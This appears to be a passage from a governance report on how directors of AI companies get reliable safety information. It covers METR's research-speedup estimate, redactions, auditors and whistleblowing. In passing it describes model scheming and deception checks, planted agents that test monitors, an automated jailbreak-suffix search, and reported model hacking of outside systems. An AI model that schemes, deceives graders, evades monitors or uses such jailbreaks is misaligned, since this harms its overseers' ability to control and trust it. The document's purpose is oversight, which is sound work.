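Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines many test results into one score. Anthropic uses its own version of one designed by Epoch AI. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

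METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models. One explanation METR considered is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later speedup look larger. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterward, the ratio would be 1.9. If Anthropic's real progress in the earlier period was 13.5 points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.4. METR also considered the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

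METR then had to estimate how much of the speedup came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

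In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run, and many quick experiments may lead nowhere. A director who heard only the staff's figure could badly misjudge the company's pace.

METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

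The most direct consequence for a board is that its information goes out of date faster. If models improve twice as fast, they change about as much in seven weeks between meetings as they used to in fourteen.

The estimate surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Anthropic had put the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier, but many readers apparently believed the speedup only when METR confirmed it. Directors who discount what managers say, as outsiders do in Harris and Raviv's model, could also use evaluators to confirm managers' claims.

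### What Anthropic removed

The terms allowed METR to tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. The redactions covered most of the best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment, and wants Congress to obtain the full version.

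Even a short phrase can change between the private and public versions of a document. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

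Later summaries of METR's own result also lost detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) has a one-sentence summary that puts Anthropic's development at around twice the speed of a year ago, but leaves out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. A board paper with one line on the assessment would probably leave out the same details.

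### Checking one claim at a time

METR asked about speed, but a board will usually also want to know whether a model is safe. Apollo Research breaks one part of that question, whether a model is scheming, into the four claims described earlier. Evaluators can check the claims separately, and checking each one requires a different kind of access.

| What the developer claims | What an evaluator would need to check it |
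|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer | The training tasks, the scores the model received and the example data |
| Strong tests found no tendency to do so | Several checkpoints, and time to run independent tests |
| The model never attempted it inside the company | Logs of what agents did, including any that monitoring missed |
| Staff would notice the model reasoning about it | The model's unedited reasoning, and permission to plant test cases |

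The first row resembles the review of training runs that Apollo Research proposes. METR's three-week tests of monitoring systems relate mainly to the last two rows. A report in this form would let a director see which claims the evaluators had checked and which they had taken on trust. If the company refused access to the training data, the first row would be blank, and a director would see the gap even if the overall verdict were "low risk".

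Access also determines whether an evaluator would catch a company that set out to deceive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. METR's work at Anthropic was deep, but it relied largely on records and interviews that Anthropic provided. In 2025 METR said the practices used in an earlier review would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

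Suppose a director sees a 9% chance that managers have made a serious honest mistake about a model and a 1% chance that they are deliberately hiding a problem. Suppose also that the evaluators would catch 80% of honest mistakes but only 10% of deceptions. If the evaluators find nothing, the total chance of a problem falls from 10% to about 3%. But deception now makes up a third of the remaining risk instead of a tenth, so a second review of the same kind would help less.

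### How bank examiners compare

When Amodei committed to embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates U.S. national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank cannot send them away, and the regulator can order it to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers.

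METR has none of these powers at Anthropic, but the public learns more from METR than from bank examiners. A bank is not allowed to publish its examiners' report, but its directors receive it and meet the examiners to discuss it. The public gets a redacted version of METR's report, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's directors have a right to the full one.

Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss a serious problem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives while roughly 65 examiners from its regulator worked there. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to them. An AI developer could likewise keep embedded evaluators from finding a problem by not telling them about the project where it arose.

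A report that reaches the board does not always lead to action either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that managers had not given the full board adequate updates on the bank's risks, and that the board had not held them to account.

Besides their legal powers, bank examiners have the advantage of a written capital requirement that applies to many banks, against which they can compare each one. METR had to devise its own ways to measure the speed of research, and its reasonable methods gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software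 around it, since better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

### Objections to METR's role

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with banks. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over the company. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms or METR published its assessment, so some of the objections can be compared with what happened next.

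METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares offices with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would disqualify an accountant from an audit. METR takes no money from developers but accepts free use of the models they sell. The main funder of nonprofit work on AI, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. It funded the organization that METR grew out of and a RAND program that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, who sits on its board.

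Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving. METR says it is funded by donations, tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports those that remain. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating without any one developer's goodwill.

METR's record also gives some evidence of independence. In May METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. In November it said publicly that it was dissatisfied with the redactions and that readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. But the November assessment also confirms part of the objection. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague who did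 not have that conflict review the person's work. An accountant who discussed a job with an audit client would normally have to leave the audit.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because few people can do these assessments, and many of them know one another. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to check METR for conflicts and publish the results. The check would cost little compared with the assessment, and the accountants would not need to understand AI. A board could require such a check before relying on METR's work.

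Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Bank examiners each cover even more employees. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or 4,000 for each of its 65 examiners. If Anthropic has 6,000, six evaluators would have 1,000 each. This comparison makes METR's staffing look somewhat better than it is, because a bank also has other regulators and a large compliance staff of its own. The ratio matters less than how much six people can investigate. METR's assessment took eleven weeks and left out most of the questions a board might ask.

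The strongest objection to these evaluators is that they lack authority. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. The company may have had a good reason, but a regulator would not have had to accept it. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

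*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that its priority was to develop the science of evaluation. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR's own account of its work.

Governments could make outside assessment harder for companies to withdraw. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules, though they still choose the auditor. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

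### Whether the findings reach directors

It is unclear whether Anthropic's directors or trustees have received METR's unredacted assessment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was to avoid helping other developers, which does not justify keeping the material from its own directors, who must keep the company's secrets. The company has the redacted material, so a director could probably demand it under the inspection right. Notes that METR keeps for itself may not be company records, and the trustees cannot use a director's right. It would be simpler for the contract to require the evaluators to send the full version to the board and the trust when they send it to managers.

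The same applies to the check that Anthropic dropped. METR could not insist on seeing how the company divided its computing power, but directors can ask for the figures, since they approve the budget that pays for it. They can also ask why managers ended the check.

It is also unclear whether METR can take a concern straight to Anthropic's directors. The directors can read its public reports, but these can take months to come out. Its review of the models Anthropic had in mid-July was published in early November. A redacted public report would be too slow for a warning about a model that staff are already using.

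A direct line would make a board more likely to hear important caveats. In the earlier example, a caveat had a 41% chance of getting through four stages of management reporting. Suppose an embedded evaluator would notice the same caveat half the time and tell the committee directly. If the two routes are independent, the committee's chance of hearing it rises to about 70%. This would work even if the evaluators were no better informed than managers, because they would report by a separate route.

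The external auditor already meets the board's audit committee without managers in the room, and evaluators could do the same. Directors without technical training could ask them which requests the company had refused, which conclusions rested on evidence removed from the public version of their report, and who on the team had disagreed. METR's team, for example, was not unanimous about the speedup. Its official review called it only plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that the company seemed to have done so.

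The board could also protect evaluators from losing access because of what they write. Managers now decide whether METR keeps its access. If they needed a vote of the outside directors to end or narrow it, they would have to explain their reasons to people who could ask METR for its side, and researchers would have less to fear when criticizing the company.

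## Committees, internal audit and staff reports to the board

Outside directors could protect an evaluator's access to the company, but they would not choose what the evaluator studies or when the report arrives. They have more control over the board's own arrangements. A board can set up a committee, appoint an internal auditor, recruit a director who has done AI research, hire its own staff and give employees a way to raise concerns with it. Each makes it easier in different ways for directors to get and understand information.

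### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Each company agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes each layer.

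The teams that train and run the models watch for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and for models that enter computer systems they should not. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three groups and makes sure the company acts on them.

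The committee therefore gets three accounts of the same controls. For example, the monitoring team might report that it caught every agent that broke the rules last quarter, while the outside auditor reports that the team caught six of the ten such agents the auditor planted. Directors without technical training can see that the accounts conflict and ask both groups to explain. The accord should mainly make information easier to obtain and check. It does little to help directors understand that information, because all three reports may be technical. It also sets no schedule for the reports, so they could be old by the time the committee meets.

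The accord carries no penalties and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves open turning the commitments into law later. Until then, a company that ignored them would mostly risk embarrassment, though a listed company that falsely told investors it was complying might also face a lawsuit.

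Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the outside assessment or what independence means. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai's own firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter standards. Still, the objection matters to a board, because directors who see only a favorable conclusion cannot tell how strict the assessment was. Desai wants every report to state what the assessors did not examine, which directors could understand without technical training.

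### What the signatories have agreed since

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the federal task force responsible for the accord told developers to report incidents. On December 3 it met the six companies, with SpaceX now representing xAI, and they agreed on deadlines. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

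The order of these dates is awkward for directors. A company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against, and the committee may meet on the day those standards take effect. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At its first meeting, a committee could probably confirm that a team, an auditor and a set of standards exist, but not that any of them works.

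It is also unclear whether existing arrangements count. Anthropic already hosts METR's evaluators, and the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". But the December statement mentions only an auditor, and METR has said it did not mean to be one. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, but it belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's.

### Internal audit

The accord's internal team resembles an ordinary internal audit team. Jonas Schuett of GovAI argued for one in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), using a common scheme called the three lines model. In this model, staff who do risky work manage its risks from day to day, specialists in risk and compliance support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. The auditors report to the board, usually through its audit committee, so their findings do not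 have to pass through the managers they concern.

Schuett argued that internal auditors could find practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company's risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta trade, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it, so the boards of companies listed there have to decide for themselves whether to have one.

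Auditors can do much of this work without understanding AI. They can check whether the company released the same weights it tested by comparing the hashes, or short fingerprints, of the two sets of files. They can check the dates in the list of models described earlier against the company's system logs. When there are too many records to read, such as approvals for access to an unreleased model, they can take a random sample. If 5% of approvals broke the rules, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

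An auditor could confirm that staff ran a test for deception exactly as the procedure described without knowing whether a deceptive model would pass it. Schuett acknowledged that the benefits of internal audit depend on whether individual auditors can recognize ineffective practices. A clean report could do harm if directors read "staff followed all testing procedures" as evidence that the model is safe. Schuett also warned that internal audit slows work down and may come under the control of senior managers.

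A company could lend researchers to its audit team, but under internal auditing standards, auditors should not review work they were responsible for within the past year. The researcher who designed a deception test this spring knows it best but should not audit it until next spring, when the company may have replaced it. A researcher from another team could audit it sooner if security rules allowed. Alternatively, embedded evaluators could judge whether the test is any good, while internal auditors check that staff ran it on the right checkpoint and reported every result.

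Internal audit makes facts much easier for directors to check and somewhat easier to obtain. It can also help keep directors' information current, since auditors work at the company all year and can notice changes between board meetings. It helps directors understand the research only if the auditors understand it themselves.

### Directors who can read the research

A director who is an expert can understand the papers without waiting for an explanation. Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has published widely on attacking and defending AI systems. In 2023 Kolter and colleagues described an automated search for strings of text that, added to a harmful request, made chatbots comply. They developed the strings on models whose weights were public, and some also worked on commercial models whose weights they had never seen.

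If a board paper reports that a new model refused all 500 harmful requests in a test, a former finance chief might find that reassuring, but Kolter would know to ask whether the testers had also searched automatically for wording that gets around the refusals.

Christiano helped develop the method of training models from human feedback that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR. Christiano could probably judge from a description of the training tasks whether a model might have earned reward by deceiving its graders. The connection with METR should help the committee understand METR's reports on OpenAI, although it makes Christiano a less neutral judge of METR's work. In a statement on joining the committee, Christiano hoped to provide "expertise and assistance" and was encouraged that the other members took the risks seriously.

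Expertise does not give a director access. The agreement with California gives Kolter some access by letting him attend company board meetings as an observer and see the safety information the board receives. In November 2025 he declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee he chairs had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference his expertise has made.

Experts also have limited time. At ten minutes each, the 400 transcripts in the earlier hacking example would take 67 hours to read. An expert could instead read 30 chosen at random in five hours. If the model did something worrying in 5% of the transcripts, the expert would have a 79% chance of reading at least one of them. If it did so in 1%, the chance would be 26%. Other directors could read the same 30 transcripts and miss the problem because they don't know what to look for. Even an expert can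 do this only if the company hands over the transcripts.

Research on other companies suggests that a committee member's type of expertise matters. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees. Share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but did not react when the member had other financial experience, such as running a company. By analogy, a director who has managed a software business may add little to a committee on model safety.

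Experts can also have other loyalties. Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008) found that companies raised more outside money after commercial bankers joined their boards. This happened mostly at companies with good credit and poor investment opportunities, which suggests that the bankers were partly serving their banks. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses and whose potential customers include AI developers. This need not bias Kolter's judgment, but the other directors should know about it.

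Once a board has an expert, the other directors may stop reading the technical papers, much as Harris and Raviv's model predicts. If they do, nobody notices when the expert is wrong. A second expert helps because the others can at least see where the two disagree.

### Staff, budget and advisers for a committee

A committee can also pay for outside advisers' time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed American companies to let their audit committees hire their own lawyers and advisers, and to pay them whatever the committee thought appropriate. No such law covers a committee on AI safety, so its budget depends on its charter or on the rest of the board.

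When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, it named two outside advisers, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official. Both knew more about security than about training models. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024. It is unclear whether the committee now has full-time staff of its own.

Full-time staff would help the board more than another director would. An analyst who works 1,800 hours a year has as much time as 75 directors who each spend two hours a month on the company's models. The analyst could also read the engineers' write-up directly, so a caveat would have to survive only two stages, the write-up and the analyst's summary. Its chance of reaching the board would be 64%, compared with 41% in the earlier example with four stages.

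Staff can help with all four parts of the cost, but only if they are on the access lists and skilled enough to follow the work. People with that skill are scarce and expensive to hire, and many would rather do research. Those who accept may hope for a research job at the company later and so go easy on its managers.

American mutual funds offer a precedent for protecting a safety analyst who reports to an AI developer's board. A fund's outside directors oversee an investment firm that knows far more about the portfolio than they do. Every fund must have a chief compliance officer, and the fund's board, including most of its independent directors, must approve the officer's appointment, pay and removal. The officer reports to the board in writing every year and meets separately with the independent directors. An AI developer's board could write the same terms into the analyst's contract.

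### Staff reports under California and EU rules

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is meant to bring employees' safety concerns to the board. Developers of the largest AI models with annual revenue above $500 million must give employees who work on serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must update whoever makes a report each month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but must not share a report with anyone accused in it.

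Quarterly updates on staff reports make information easier for directors to obtain, because they don't have to know what to ask for. But a report filed just after one update may not reach them for three months, and the person who filed it hears from the company more often than the directors do. The process also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risks being reported, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify.

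At OpenAI, the law probably requires reports to go to the directors of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, not the foundation's directors. The Safety and Security Committee would have to rely on its members' access to the company's board to see them, and would do better to ask for its own copy. A board can also set stricter rules than the law does. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy and take complaints about that executive to the board.

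The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with directors' responsibilities. It is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The usual way to comply with the safety and security chapter is to make a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing the largest risks. An executive who does not also run research or product development has to monitor those risks, and someone such as the head of internal audit has to assure the overseers that the company's processes work.

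The code also commits signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The accord, at least as published, names the groups but provides them no resources. The code's examples of a healthy safety culture include anonymous surveys that show staff feel comfortable raising concerns. These surveys can help a director who has received no reports tell whether nothing is wrong or employees are afraid to speak up.

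### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees' willingness to speak became a public issue at OpenAI in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an alleged leak of confidential information to an outside AI safety organization. A week later the three denied in an open letter that they had mishandled information. They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account.

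*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. Korbak was told the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

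OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what information they had shared or how.

The researchers could have broken a rule on confidential material while trying in good faith to help an evaluator, and OpenAI could have enforced the rule sincerely and still frightened other employees. Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI has not published its investigation. The Safety and Security Committee could ask to read the investigation and the messages to METR. It could also ask how the company treated other employees who broke the same rule, perhaps for a commercial reason. Lighter treatment for them would support the researchers' account.

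The three dismissed researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely or disagree openly. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports their warning of a "chilling" effect. They have an interest in this claim, and nobody has published a measure of how many employees now keep quiet. But the effect does not depend on OpenAI being in the wrong. Employees who do not know exactly what the three did cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, and may avoid all of them. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, such as confidentiality, but the lack of detail probably makes this worse.

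The table shows how likely the board is to hear about a problem from at least one employee, assuming that employees who know about it are equally likely to report it and decide independently.

| Employees who know | Each has a 20% chance of reporting | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 99% | 87% |

Fear is most likely to keep a problem from the board when few people know about it. If 40 people know, the board will probably hear even when each is four times less likely to speak. If only two know, as may happen on a project with restricted access, the same drop cuts the board's chance of hearing from about one in three to one in ten. In practice, employees also influence each other, so one dismissal could silence many of them at once.

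OpenAI had faced a similar dispute before, after it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said in a podcast interview that he had shared a memo on weak security with some directors, that managers were unhappy about it, and that the company cited the memo when it fired him. OpenAI said that raising these concerns with the board had not led to his dismissal.

Speaking up inside the company may not be enough either. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. It is unclear whether any director heard those warnings. SB 53's quarterly rule exists for cases like this, but it works only if employees use the formal process and don't just talk to their manager.

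SB 53 also forbids companies to punish employees for making certain reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with the authority to investigate, but it does not name outside evaluators. Employees at a company that hosts evaluators therefore need a written rule on what they may tell the evaluators. A board could approve that rule and require the committee's consent before managers dismiss anyone for breaking it.

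Stubben and Welch (2020) studied records from a large provider of whistleblowing hotlines and found that companies whose employees used them more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This is most likely because managers heard about problems while they were still small. A fall in the number of reports is therefore not necessarily good news for directors.

### Whether more channels mean more to read

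If a committee receives 40 pages a quarter from each of five sources (the monitoring teams, internal audit, the outside auditor, the staff reporting line and its own advisers), it has 800 pages a year to read. At two minutes a page, that would take about 27 hours, as long as a typical director of a large company spends reading for all of a year's full board meetings. At the typical twenty seconds a page, it would take less than five hours, but the reader would probably miss the caveats that the extra sources exist to provide.

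Schuett recommended that companies coordinate their internal and external auditors to avoid repeating work. This saves reading time, but overlapping reviews can reveal problems. The committee in the earlier example learned that monitoring had missed four of ten planted agents only because two groups had examined the same controls. A reasonable compromise is to have several groups examine the few controls that matter most, such as the monitoring of agents with internet access, and to divide the rest among them.

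A committee can also ask its staff to begin each set of papers with a page on where the sources disagree, which findings remain unresolved and who is responsible for each. Directors would then read the full reports only on those points. The staff would need to see the original reports, and directors should sometimes read one in full to check that the page is accurate.

Having several auditors can make each less careful, because each may assume that another has examined the difficult part. The committee can prevent some of this by asking each auditor to list what they did not check and looking for anything that appears on every list.

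If the committee still has too much to read, it can drop a source that has given it no new information for a year. It should keep the staff reporting line, though, because the line adds no reading when nobody uses it.
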